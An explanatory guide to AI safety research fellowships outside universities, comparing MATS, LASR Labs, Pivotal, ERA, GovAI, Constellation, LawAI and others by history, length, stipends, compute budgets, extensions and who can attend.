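# AI safety research fellowships outside universities: what they offer and how they are structured

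## What is an AI safety research fellowship outside a university?

An AI safety research fellowship is a fixed-term, funded position for doing research on the risks of artificial intelligence, usually with a mentor and a group of peers. It is not a degree programme. Most of the organisations that offer these fellowships outside universities are non-profits in Berkeley, London, Cambridge and Washington, and their programmes last from a few weeks to two years.

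AI safety research is the study of how to keep increasingly capable AI systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Technical researchers work on the systems themselves, for example by examining a model's internals to explain its behaviour (interpretability) or by testing whether safeguards would hold against a model that tried to get round them (control). Governance researchers work on the laws, standards and institutions that govern AI.

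### The parts of a fellowship

One example is MATS, a non-profit that began as the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme. Its summer 2026 programme was a full-time fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, with a planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Fellows who start a programme together are called a cohort. A mentor is an experienced researcher who guides a fellow's project, often while working for another organisation. That summer's mentors came from organisations including Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a Berkeley non-profit.

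Applicants to MATS first choose one or more tracks, which are broad research areas such as empirical research or policy. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* page lists seven tracks, including biosecurity and the founding of new organisations. Each track contains several streams, which are groups of fellows working on a common research agenda under one mentor or mentoring team. Fellows also have a research manager, a programme employee who works alongside the mentor to help them plan and finish their research. At MATS, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week.

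Fellows receive a stipend, which is a living allowance for the length of the programme rather than an employee's salary. They also receive a separate compute budget to pay for running or training AI models.

In return, the programme expects fellows to produce a paper, report, policy memo, dataset or piece of software. The required output can be modest. MATS traditionally asks for a research plan midway and a talk at a closing symposium, and fellows in a six-week mathematical residency at PIBBSS, a research organisation, aim to produce a research proposal. After the main programme, fellows who need more time can apply for an extension, which provides further months of funding. A visiting position is a longer fixed-term place at a research centre and gives more independence than a short mentored programme.

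### What a fellowship is not

Fellows are supposed to finish a fellowship having made something, whereas a course teaches students a syllabus. ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London for engineers who want to move into the field, is a course in this sense. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, calls it a skills on-ramp to the research programmes. Some fellowships include a course, though fellows may not take it very seriously. The summer 2023 cohort at MATS began with a month of training that included four discussion sessions on a standard alignment curriculum. About a quarter of the participants attended none, probably because many mentors had set their own reading and some had told their fellows to give the course low priority.

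A fellowship is harder to distinguish from an internship. An intern normally works on the host's projects under its staff, whereas a fellow may have a mentor at one organisation and get money, a desk and colleagues from another. But some fellows work much as interns do. In summer 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, planned to have its MATS fellows work in its offices and to choose projects with them based partly on its own research goals. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the project's direction and let the fellows decide how to carry it out.

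A research grant to an individual pays for a project but does not in itself supply a mentor or a cohort. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round of its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. MATS's *Program Overview* for winter 2024–25 draws the same contrast between independent remote research and a programme with a shared office, shared housing and a community manager. A grant can also help extend a fellowship. In that MATS cohort, fellows who had won money from the Long-Term Future Fund or another funder could go on to the extension, subject to their mentor's review.

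A PhD is a degree that takes years, and a postdoc is a research post, usually at a university, for someone who already holds a doctorate. Both are temporary and supervised, like a fellowship, and the longest fellowships compete with them directly. The MATS Residency, a visiting position of 6 to 24 months that MATS announced in August 2026, has a track for people who want a two-year staff researcher role "rather than a PhD or postdoc". Residents receive a salary, medical insurance and a retirement plan, as an employee would. Their position still differs from an ordinary research job in that it has an end date and they bring their own agenda.

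### Why the programmes grew up outside universities

Careers advice in AI safety used to start with university. According to *AI safety researcher career review*, an older guide, the usual first step was a PhD in machine learning at a good school, because academic centres and DeepMind held a large share of the best positions and were likely to require one. People who later built or defended a different route have given several reasons for it.

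Universities have a shortage of academics who know about AI safety. "I work in a university where no one really knows about AI safety," a panellist called Pablo told prospective students in *AI Safety Applying to Graduate Studies*, and he advised them to look for a supervisor with an open mind. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* also says that a supervisor has many students on different topics and may not be an expert in any one student's area. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, concedes that a doctorate trains people to get research ideas to work but does very little to help them judge whether the results matter for safety. The exception is a department where other students or academics care about that question, and they do not expect most students to be in one.

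Another reason is time, since a PhD takes three to seven years depending on the country. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* treats this as a serious drawback for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. The reply in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* is that a student can leave if something better turns up, at some risk of upsetting the advisor. Waiting to start adds further delay. MATS's Residency page, *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, lists employers' hiring cycles among the constraints on researchers who are otherwise ready for a role in the field. The same constraint applies at least as strongly to doctoral programmes that admit students once a year. MATS, which is moving to three cohorts a year, closed applications for its autumn 2026 cohort on June 7 and set the start for September 28, less than four months later.

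The reason programme organisers stress most is the shortage of mentors, many of whom work at companies and non-profits. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, argues that new researchers often need an apprenticeship with "a scarce group of mentors", partly to gain knowledge that is hard to write down. Enrolling in a university department does not give a newcomer access to mentors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Redwood Research. A programme that handles selection, housing, money and office space makes it easier for these mentors to take someone on, and MATS describes this as part of its purpose.

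It is harder to say how scarce mentors are. In its retrospective on summer 2023, MATS called mentor time its limiting constraint, and after a broad call for mentors it had turned away only about two of the people who expressed interest. But it also attributed the cap on that cohort's size to a lack of funding. The cohort had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, or four fellows per mentor, while the plan for summer 2026 had 1.2 fellows per mentor. This change suggests that the supply of willing mentors has grown faster than the number of places, though it doesn't prove that each fellow gets more attention, because several mentors now often share one project.

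Gleave and his co-authors think the move away from universities has gone too far. They are concerned about research leads, who can generate research ideas, pick out the good ones and eventually supervise others. They estimate that this skill takes around five years to acquire, and they consider professors in top departments comparable to senior team leads at the largest AI companies. They think non-profits often have pre-set agendas and junior staff who may not mentor well. This is a good argument against treating a fellowship as a substitute for a doctorate, but a much weaker one against using it as a way into the field. Gleave and his co-authors estimate that most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. The standard arrangement at MATS exceeds this, with at least an hour every week, but lasts only about three months.

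Part of the dispute is about the counterfactual effect of fellowships, which is the difference between what happened to fellows and what would have happened to the same people without the fellowship. This question complicates the case for the PhD as much as the case for the alternatives. In the discussion beneath the essay by Gleave and colleagues, a defender of doctoral training said that most of the PhD students he had seen became fine researchers even under flawed advisors, but conceded that the admission process might account for much of this.

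### From summer programmes to MATS

The early programmes were very short. In June 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that worked on the mathematics of AI alignment, ran a 16-day Summer Fellows programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that taught reasoning skills. The 14 attendees ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) gives their schedule: a four-day retreat, two days on MIRI's research agenda, three days of joint research and three of miscellaneous exercises, with rest days between. This was closer to a crash course than to a fellowship as defined above. MIRI also used the programme to recruit, and had taken on one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 edition.

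AI Safety Camp put research at the centre. Its volunteer organisers published their plan in early 2018, aiming in part to get round the "bottleneck" of "few experts being available to train or organize aspiring researchers". They proposed using very little expert time. Participants would suggest the projects and work in small teams, and advisors would come in mainly at the beginning and the end. The organisers presented the camp as a cheap way for people to find out whether research suited them, and did not see it as a full replacement for a PhD or a master's degree.

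The first AI Safety Camp took place on Gran Canaria that April. The organisers accepted 25 of the 32 applicants, but four of those accepted could not come. Five teams prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together for ten days. The organisers insisted that the camp was not a summer school and had no teachers. Their report also shows the weakness of the design: many senior researchers were slow to answer requests for advice, and the teams had to find their own advisors. A second camp followed in Prague from October 4 to 14, 2018. The format has lasted. After seven years, the organisers were raising money for an eleventh edition, with a stated focus on people outside the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

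MATS instead started with a mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a group at Stanford University, asked facilitators of an introductory AI safety course to recommend promising participants, interviewed them, and gave them a paid six-week trial at ten hours a week. Hubinger did all the mentoring. Each participant wrote a clearer, expanded version of an existing piece of research, usually a forum post, and Hubinger used the results to decide who should go on to two months of original research. The trial ended in December 2021, and the first outside funding dates from about the same time. Open Philanthropy's grant page for the second cohort, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, dates the funder's earlier support to November 2021.

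MATS, the best-known alternative to the university, began with ties to Stanford. It grew quickly, from one mentor to the 17 listed in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* announcement. That cohort also introduced the forerunners of today's research managers. MATS later explained that fellows could take problems to these support staff that they would not raise with a mentor who was also evaluating them.

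MATS separated from Stanford in stages. Open Philanthropy still described the fourth cohort, in summer 2023, as a collaboration with the Stanford initiative. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) already used the name "MATS, formerly SERI MATS" in their retrospective on that cohort. MATS is now an independent US non-profit. It sometimes supports mentors at the University of California, Berkeley, but it is not formally part of that university, and it warns its fellows that they will not get student cards.

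### The main forms

The programmes now take a few forms. The short ones are typically mentored and last about three months. Among those Larkin describes, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge lasts 10 weeks, and LASR Labs in London, where small teams carry a project through to publication, lasts 13. The five-month Astra Fellowship in Berkeley is between the short programmes and the visiting positions in length.

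| Form | Length | Independence | Typical entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research camp, such as AI Safety Camp in 2018 | About six weeks of preparation online, then ten days together | High: teams choose their own topics and have advisors but no teachers | Newcomers already convinced that the field matters, some without research experience |
| Short mentored programme, such as MATS, ERA or LASR Labs | 10 to 13 weeks | Limited at first: at MATS, fellows settle the project with a mentor and gain freedom as they go | Early-career researchers and career changers, with or without a doctorate |
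| Extension, as at MATS | 6 to 12 months | Greater: fellows develop their own research with continued mentoring | Fellows who showed promise in the main programme |
| Visiting position, such as the Residency at MATS | 6 to 24 months | High: residents pursue their own agenda, with a progress review about every 12 weeks | Experienced researchers with a substantial body of work |

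## How do programmes of a few weeks to three months work?

A short mentored programme has to fit a research project into about three months, including the time a newcomer needs to find a question worth working on. Some programmes offer extra months to fellows who have made a good start. Others put several people on one project, or have mentors propose the topics. Programmes of three to six weeks usually aim to teach new skills or produce a research plan rather than complete a project.

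### Twelve weeks at MATS

The winter 2027 cohort at MATS will run from January 19 to April 10. MATS will place fellows in Berkeley or London, depending on their mentor's preference, and will pay for their housing, meals and travel. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* page, fellows get a place to live in Berkeley but a housing stipend in London.

Fellows usually settle their project after they arrive. MATS (2026) says that fellows spend the early weeks refining or rethinking a first idea, getting used to their mentor's way of working and learning what good progress looks like on an open-ended problem. The procedure varies by stream. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, mentors in the stream led by Anthropic researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try them out before stating their preferences. From the second week, each fellow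 works on one project under the mentor who pitched it. The Alignment Research Center expects most of its fellows to work on several projects during their stay.

This leaves perhaps ten weeks for the research itself. MATS asks for 40 hours a week, or 480 hours over a 12-week programme. Fellows write a proposal or research plan as their first milestone, then keep revising their questions and methods. They can go to seminars, workshops and weekly lightning talks, where fellows present their interests informally. There are also social events every week, such as parties, hikes or film nights.

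Fellows share an office, meals and housing, which also helps their research because they can see how other people work before committing to work with them. Marius Hobbhahn, a fellow in the winter 2022–23 cohort, now runs Apollo Research, an alignment organisation in London. He told MATS that Apollo would almost certainly not exist without the programme, because founders need to know and trust each other. MATS chose to publish this testimonial, so it is weak evidence about the typical fellow. But living and working together plausibly builds that trust, and this would be hard to reproduce in a remote programme.

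The 12 weeks end with a symposium where fellows present posters to others in the AI safety community. Many projects are unfinished at this point. Fellows in the Anthropic stream often get funding and mentoring afterwards to finish theirs, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author.

### Changes in the terms at MATS

MATS changed its stipend, compute budget or length with each of its last three cohorts.

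| Cohort | Length | Stipend | Compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 (June to August) | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $12,000 in total |
| Autumn 2026 (September 28 to December 4) | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month |
| Winter 2027 (January 19 to April 10) | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $8,000 a month, or up to $16,000 in technical streams |

The monthly MATS stipend will be 28% higher in winter than in autumn. Comparing it with the summer stipend is harder because MATS quoted totals for the summer and has quoted monthly amounts since. Its home page lists $1,250 a week for living costs and $2,000 a week for compute. These are exactly a quarter of the monthly amounts for autumn, so MATS apparently counts four weeks to a month. If so, the stipend was $1,250 a week in both summer and autumn and will rise to $1,600 in winter, or $19,200 for the programme. If MATS pays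 by the calendar month instead, the winter total will be about $17,700.

The compute budget has grown much faster. It doubled from about $1,000 a week in summer to $2,000 in autumn, and in winter the ceiling will be $4,000 for technical fellows and $2,000 for fellows in non-technical streams. The compute budget was smaller than the stipend in summer, but in winter technical fellows will be able to spend up to two and a half times their stipend on running and training models.

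### The extension

MATS awards its 6 to 12 month extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. The research plan and the poster therefore also serve as an application for the extension. The extension usually starts about two weeks after the main programme ends, and fellows can work in Berkeley, in London or remotely.

Winter 2027 fellows who continue into the extension will receive $7,680 a month, 20% more than in the main programme, and further support for compute. MATS does not list housing among the extension's terms, so fellows may have to pay rent out of their stipend.

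In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for the extension, or more than 80% according to its winter 2027 announcement. In January 2026, MATS reported that about 75% of all fellows continued into the extension. If both figures describe the same cohorts and nearly every accepted applicant takes up the place, about 94% of fellows applied, so very few chose to stop after the 12 weeks.

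MATS also estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. This is consistent with its other figures, since the extension would make up about 62% of the total if three-quarters of a cohort stayed on for six more months each. Most fellows therefore spend nine months or more in the programme, with a review after the first three.

A mentor could reasonably endorse a fellow whose first idea failed, since MATS says the fellows who thrive there are willing to revise or abandon their initial ideas. The high acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that most of the original projects went well. About one in five applicants does not get the extra months.

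### LASR Labs, Pivotal, ERA and GovAI

LASR Labs aims to take participants from a research question to a submitted paper in one programme. Its winter 2027 programme will last 13 weeks, from January 11 to April 9, at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that houses several of the organisations in this section. In the first week, participants study and criticise a handful of possible projects and state their preferences, which staff use to match them into teams of three or four. Each team then has 12 weeks to write and submit a paper under an experienced supervisor.

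A LASR team of three or four puts 36 to 48 person-weeks into its paper after week 0. A MATS fellow who takes a six-month extension spends about 38 weeks in total, so a LASR team can do a similar amount of work in a third of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the team's advantage, because teammates spend time coordinating and some experiments have to wait for the results of other experiments. LASR also counts a paper as finished if the team posts it as a preprint, which requires no peer review.

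Participants give up some practice in finding their own research question. LASR Labs itself argues that the choice of question is often the most important decision in a project, and that learning to judge which projects are promising often takes many years. A week of comparing other people's proposals can do little more than begin to teach this skill.

Pivotal, also based at LISA, gives fellows less time but keeps the projects separate. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) announced a nine-week cohort, from June 29 to August 28, 2026. It had places for about 25 fellows, each with an external mentor, and the typical result was a paper or policy brief. Pivotal offers strong projects up to six more months, and it accepted about 90% of the fellows from the previous cohort who applied for an extension. Häberli and colleagues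 call the extension "a substantial part of what the fellowship offers". Nine weeks is little time for a newcomer to choose a problem, run experiments and write them up, so the short first phase is easier to justify when most fellows who apply for an extension get one.

ERA will start its next 10-week fellowship in Cambridge on January 18, 2027. It covers technical safety, governance and technical AI governance, a field between the two that includes methods for checking AI developers' claims about their systems. ERA chooses its fellows first, then helps them develop project ideas and matches them with mentors, whereas applicants to MATS and Pivotal pick a stream or mentor when they apply. ERA's order suits someone whose idea doesn't fit any listed mentor's agenda, but that person has to accept a place before knowing who the mentor will be. ERA's strongest fellows can continue as Research Scholars,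 in full-time funded positions of six months or more.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gives fellows the most explicit freedom over their topic. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes a twelve-week programme in London from January 18 to April 9. Fellows will spend the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal with a supervisor's input. That leaves ten weeks for the project, but governance fellows also have a wider choice of formats for their final work. They can write an op-ed or blog post as well as a report, white paper or journal article, so they can choose one that fits the time they have.

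GovAI runs an applied track on the same dates for people who want to do something other than traditional research. GovAI or a partner organisation pitches the projects. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience among the partners in summer 2026.

The table gives the terms from each programme's latest announcement, which covers the summer 2026 cohort for Pivotal and the winter 2027 cohort for the other four.

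| Programme | Length | Place | Stipend | Other costs covered | Compute | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | Berkeley or London | $6,400 a month | Housing, meals, travel | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 in technical streams | 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | £15,000 | Food, flights | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | London | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | Travel, weekday meals, £2,000 towards housing for people from outside London | Included, amount not stated | Up to 6 months |
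| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge | £10,000 | Travel, meals during working hours | None stated | 6 months or more for top fellows |
| GovAI | 12 weeks | London | £12,000, which GovAI calls a salary | Travel support, weekday lunches | None stated | None stated |

Stipends differ partly because programmes differ in length. ERA and GovAI both pay about £1,000 a week and LASR Labs about £1,150, while Pivotal's basic stipend came to about £670 a week, or £890 for senior fellows. These rates can change quickly. LASR Labs offered £11,000 for its 13-week programme in summer 2026 and raised its stipend by more than a third for the next cohort.

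Compute budgets are harder to compare. In *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, Pivotal promised at least £2,500 for compute for an earlier cohort in 2026. Most fellows in that programme produced a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. A technical fellow at MATS could spend more than £2,500 on compute in a week. The difference may not matter for a governance project, but someone who wants to train models should ask about the budget before accepting a place.

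The winter programmes overlap almost completely, so an applicant can attend only one. This may be partly why MATS and LASR Labs, which recruit many of the same people, both raised their stipends for winter 2027.

### Courses and residencies of three to six weeks

ARENA teaches the engineering skills that technical fellowships tend to assume. Its ninth edition began at LISA on October 5, 2026 and runs until November 6, with places for about 30 people. The first week is an optional review of neural networks. ARENA then spends a week each on the following subjects:

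- transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and interpretability
- reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards
- evaluations, or tests of what a model can and will do
- a final project, usually the replication of a published result.

Participants spend most of the early days programming in pairs and working through set exercises. The material is interconnected, so they have to attend the whole programme except the optional week.

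Four or five weeks of this can teach a competent programmer to build, inspect and test small models. It can't teach much about choosing a research question, because the curriculum supplies the questions until the last week. That week is long enough to reproduce a known result and perhaps extend it a little. ARENA's alumni have gone on to MATS, LASR Labs and Pivotal, which suggests that many use it as preparation. But applications for the winter 2027 cohorts at MATS and LASR Labs closed in September, before the current course began, so a participant who wanted to show either programme what they had learned at ARENA would have to wait for a later cohort.

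PIBBSS and Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment, ran a six-week residency at LISA in January and February 2026. Residents worked with mentors who had already connected deep mathematics with practical machine learning, and received $6,000 to $15,000 depending on seniority. Exceptional applicants could take part remotely if they needed to fit the residency around an academic job.

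The organisers treated the residency as a pilot. Iliad's *Announcement* of its successors divided the work between a month-long taught course, the Iliad Intensive, and a three-month research fellowship. According to Iliad, three months would give fellows "adequate time to generate substantial research outputs". This suggests that six weeks had been too short for such outputs, at least for people new to the field. Six weeks is still a sensible length for producing a research proposal, the residency's stated aim, and may be enough for an established mathematician to find out whether alignment has problems worth pursuing.

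Iliad's later programmes have also varied in length. In August 2026, Iliad ran an accelerated three-week Intensive in Berkeley, with a $5,000 allowance for travel and housing. It plans to run the next research fellowship still open to applicants in October for 14 weeks, from December 1, 2026 to March 5, 2027, in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows may take the last two weeks of the year off, which would leave 12 weeks of work, the same as at MATS.

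### Part-time programmes

Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS) lets students and early-career researchers work on a project while they study or hold a job. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub organises the programme and matches participants with experienced researchers. According to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MARS V* listing, teams in the 2026 edition prepared for two to four weeks, met in Cambridge for one week in July, and then worked remotely for 8 to 10 weeks at 8 to 15 hours a week or more. The Hub offered accommodation, meals and travel funding for the week in Cambridge, and each team had at least $2,000 for compute.

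If the week together counts as 40 hours, a participant who kept to these figures put in roughly 100 to 190 hours, not counting the preparation. This is between a fifth and two-fifths of the time a MATS fellow spends in 12 weeks. Several people can still finish a small study in that time, especially if a mentor has already narrowed down the question. They are less likely to complete a project that changes direction halfway through, because a week lost to a failed experiment is a larger share of the total.

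In 2018, AI Safety Camp teams worked remotely first and met in person at the end, the reverse of the order at MARS. Meeting at the end gives people the most time together when they have results to discuss and write up. Meeting at the start, as at MARS, helps strangers agree on a plan before they have to rely on calls and messages. MARS also supplies a mentor, whereas the camp's teams had to find their own advisors.

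SPAR is a part-time mentored programme that shares some mentors with full-time ones. Nina Panickssery, a researcher at Anthropic and a former MATS fellow, has mentored cohorts at both SPAR and MATS. Naci Cankaya, who now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied AI hardware and its supply chains under one mentor at SPAR and another at MATS. MATS chose to present these two cases, but they show that a part-time project can belong to the same line of research as a full-time fellowship.

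A part-time programme lets someone who is unsure about research try it without leaving their job. Participants get a mentor's opinion and perhaps some written work to show when applying for a fellowship, but much less of the daily contact with other researchers that Hobbhahn valued at MATS.

### Who can attend full-time and in person

MATS is the easiest to attend full-time for people with few savings, because it provides housing or pays towards it on top of the stipend. At GovAI and ERA, fellows who relocate apparently have to pay rent out of their £1,000-a-week stipend. This may be comfortable for someone who can give up a room elsewhere, but much less so for someone with a mortgage or a family at home.

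The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) will run another Cambridge fellowship from February 1 to April 9, 2027. It will also pay £1,000 a week, but it adds £7,000 for people who relocate, which suggests how much moving can cost. Over ten weeks, someone who moves will receive £17,000 from LawAI, compared with £10,000 from ERA. ERA offers extra financial help in special cases, but describes it as support for career transitions.

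ARENA pays no stipend but covers housing, food, travel and visa expenses. Participants therefore spend little to attend, but they lose up to five weeks of income. ARENA wants to ensure that finances don't keep anyone out. Covering expenses achieves this for a student between terms, but not for a parent who pays rent in another city.

Time away from work or study can be as much of an obstacle as money. Winter programmes run through the middle of the university year. The MATS and Pivotal summer cohorts fit more easily into a long vacation, but LASR Labs' summer 2026 programme continued until October 16. Employees need about three months of leave and may not know until near the end whether they will get an extension. At MATS the extension then starts within about two weeks, leaving little time to negotiate with an employer. The high acceptance rate for extensions reduces this risk, but people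 with savings can bear it more easily.

Visas restrict the choice further. About half of MATS fellows are international. MATS supports J-1 visas, a US category for exchange visitors, for fellows who need them in Berkeley, but it offers no visa support for London. GovAI can sponsor three-month temporary work visas for the UK, though fellows must spend some of the processing time in the country where they apply. LASR Labs helps participants apply under the UK's Government Authorised Exchange scheme, and ERA offers visa support.

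Some programmes make exceptions for people who can't meet the standard terms. GovAI sometimes adjusts its fellowship for senior candidates with exceptional profiles. MATS considers remote participation case by case, partly for people with family obligations, and can reduce the commitment to 20 hours a week for exceptionally strong candidates with other responsibilities. Fellows who need a J-1 visa can't work part-time in Berkeley, so they would have to work part-time remotely or from the UK. These exceptions mostly help people with a strong record, so a carer or employee without such a record has a better chance of taking part through MARS or SPAR, which expect participants to have other commitments.

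## What do visiting positions of up to two years offer?

The longer posts at research centres give people more time for their own questions, but how much of their research they can choose varies a lot. In the Astra Fellowship, the host organisation usually proposes projects and a mentor guides the fellow through one. One-year scholars at GovAI and LawAI choose more of their work and have a supervisor or mentor. Residents at MATS bring their own agenda and have to satisfy a panel about every 12 weeks.

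### Astra and the Visiting Fellowship

Constellation is a research centre in Berkeley where people from dozens of AI safety organisations share an office. It runs Astra for people who want a mentor and the Visiting Fellowship for people who already have one or don't need one. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, Astra is a five-month, in-person programme with a stipend of $8,400 a month, or $42,000 in total. The current cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

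Astra's monthly stipend is $2,000 higher than the one MATS will pay this winter. But MATS also provides housing in Berkeley, while Constellation's list of Astra benefits includes shared meals and a workspace but not housing. An Astra fellow who has to rent a room in Berkeley could easily have less money left over than a MATS fellow.

Constellation divides Astra into two streams, similar to MATS's tracks. In the empirical stream, fellows do machine learning research on subjects such as AI control and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check). According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, the host organisation pitches several projects, and each fellow chooses one with a mentor. The fellow then meets the mentor and a research manager every week, and can spend up to $15,000 a month on compute, or $75,000 over five months. Past fellows'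 work includes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese language model.

Fellows in the strategy and governance stream get the same stipend. They have $2,000 for travel to workshops and conferences instead of a compute budget, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*. Most work on topics related to their mentor's research priorities.

Constellation says it created this stream partly because employers in its building had told it that even candidates from established AI safety programmes frequently lack the strategic thinking and initiative that full-time jobs require. Constellation was advertising a new programme when it wrote this, but if employers do see such a gap, a first fellowship of three months may not be enough preparation for governance work, and some people will need a second.

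A few strategy fellows have no mentor. Constellation considers people for this route if they have several years of full-time experience in the field, and its staff support their work on a neglected problem such as the concentration of power. Among the fellows with mentors, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in Astra's first cohort on a scenario that became *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how AI might develop. They later co-founded the AI Futures Project.

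Fellows in Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* have more freedom than anyone at Astra because they bring their own work. They stay for three to six months and set their own hours. Constellation lists no compulsory activities but expects fellows to be in the office at least three days a week on average. A new cohort starts every quarter, and nobody can take part for more than six months in any two-year period.

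Constellation covers travel, housing and weekday meals for Visiting Fellows but doesn't pay them a stipend, although its *Contact us* page describes the programme as "funded". The lack of a stipend matters little to researchers whose university or employer keeps paying them during the visit. Those living on savings would have to say so in their application, and Constellation may then arrange a paid residency or help them look for funding.

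Constellation was blunter about whom the programme suits in an earlier call for applications. It contrasted the programme with a mentorship programme or a job, and wanted people who already had funding and either a mentor or enough experience to direct most of their own work. It mainly offered them the company of other researchers, who might hear about a project over lunch and offer to help. This is a good reason to visit for someone who normally works far from Berkeley, but a newcomer without a project would have little to discuss.

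### One-year scholar posts at GovAI and LawAI

GovAI employs its Research Scholars for 12 months. They can do policy, social science or technical research, advise policymakers, or start an applied project, according to GovAI's *Research Scholar*. Some past scholars have gone on temporary secondment to governments to support policymaking. Others helped define technical AI governance as a field, and one project led to a new organisation for dialogue between countries on AI governance. These examples show what the post permits, but GovAI chose them, so they may not be typical.

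A member of GovAI's team or wider network supervises each scholar, typically in weekly meetings, according to GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026), an advert from July. Each scholar also has a separate mentor and a research manager, and gets comments from colleagues at regular work-in-progress sessions. GovAI will consider people who want to spend most of the year on applied work, such as organising events or founding an organisation, and says that some of its most impactful scholars have done this.

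In that advert, GovAI listed typical salaries of £75,000 to £103,500 in London and $100,000 to $165,000 in Washington. The minimums are the same as in an earlier version, but the maximums have risen by about 9% in London, from £95,000, and 10% in Washington, from $150,000. Scholars also get a 10% employer pension contribution and £5,000 a year for professional development.

Scholars can't renew the contract, but they can apply for a longer post at GovAI when it ends. The most obvious is Research Fellow, a staff role on a renewable two-year contract. According to GovAI's *Research Fellow*, GovAI asks applicants for substantial research experience and, late in the application, a detailed agenda for their first two years. Research Fellows also supervise junior researchers, including those on GovAI's three-month fellowships.

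The scholar post, though more junior, is freer in one respect, because GovAI builds the year around the scholar's own career. Research Fellows have a lot of autonomy in choosing projects, but GovAI expects them to advance its core research priorities. The salaries also overlap. GovAI typically pays Research Fellows £84,000 to £103,500 in London and $134,500 to $170,000 in Washington, and the best-paid scholars in London earn as much as the best-paid fellows there. For an experienced researcher who qualifies for both posts, the main advantages of the fellow post are the longer contract and the chance to stay.

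LawAI, the legal research institute in Cambridge, has a similar one-year post with somewhat less freedom. LawAI's *Research Scholar 2026* invited applications in either US law and policy or EU law, and offered $100,000 to $140,000, or $125,000 to $175,000 for Senior Research Scholars. An earlier advert, LawAI's *(Senior) Research Scholar (General Track)*, had maximums of $121,000 and $154,000. Its rough guide was that people with a relevant graduate degree and under five years of experience should expect to be Research Scholars, while those with ten years or more would probably get the senior title.

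LawAI adapts its mentoring to each scholar, whether a new researcher who wants guidance or an expert with a settled focus. Scholars may divide their time between their own research and legal analysis that governments or companies request. LawAI warns that clients set the research agenda on some projects in the EU direction and want answers at fairly short notice. It therefore doesn't let scholars in that direction have other professional commitments during the year. Client work leaves less time for a long article, but a scholar who wants to learn what policymakers need may find it more useful than a year of undisturbed research.

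People who want to write long articles have had another option since 2026. LawAI's *Academic Fellowship* lasts two years, pays $130,000 a year and requires no teaching or client work. Fellows choose their own questions, methods and conclusions, and can publish without LawAI's approval. But LawAI selects them partly by how well their interests fit its own, and the fellowship is only for legal scholars who plan to apply for academic posts at US law schools.

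### The MATS Residency and its three tracks

The Residency at MATS will have places for up to 30 people a year. Residents work full-time for 6 to 24 months on research they have proposed themselves. MATS will pay $155,000 to $285,000 a year, depending on seniority, experience and the cost of living near the resident's office. The minimum annual pay is 68% more than a fellow on the winter 2027 extension would receive in a year.

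MATS sets no fixed limit on compute and provides it according to what the research needs, though residents presumably have to make a case for a very large experiment. They can work from MATS's offices in Berkeley, London or Washington and move between them. They must spend at least a third of the Residency in person at these offices, which is about eight months for a two-year resident.

Applicants choose one of three tracks. The Bridge track lasts 6 to 24 months and helps experienced people apply their expertise to AI safety. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* lists cybersecurity, epidemiology and liability law among its target fields. Newcomers to AI safety begin with an orientation week and a "Translation Sprint", and the first research block can be as short as six to eight weeks if timing matters. Bridge residents also use a Placement Desk, which tracks job openings and provides referral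 letters.

The Bridge track is for professors who want to use a sabbatical to redirect their research and for recent PhDs who would otherwise take a postdoc. It can also occupy people while they wait for a job. In its launch announcement, MATS listed its own alumni who temporarily can't join a leading AI company among the people the track is for.

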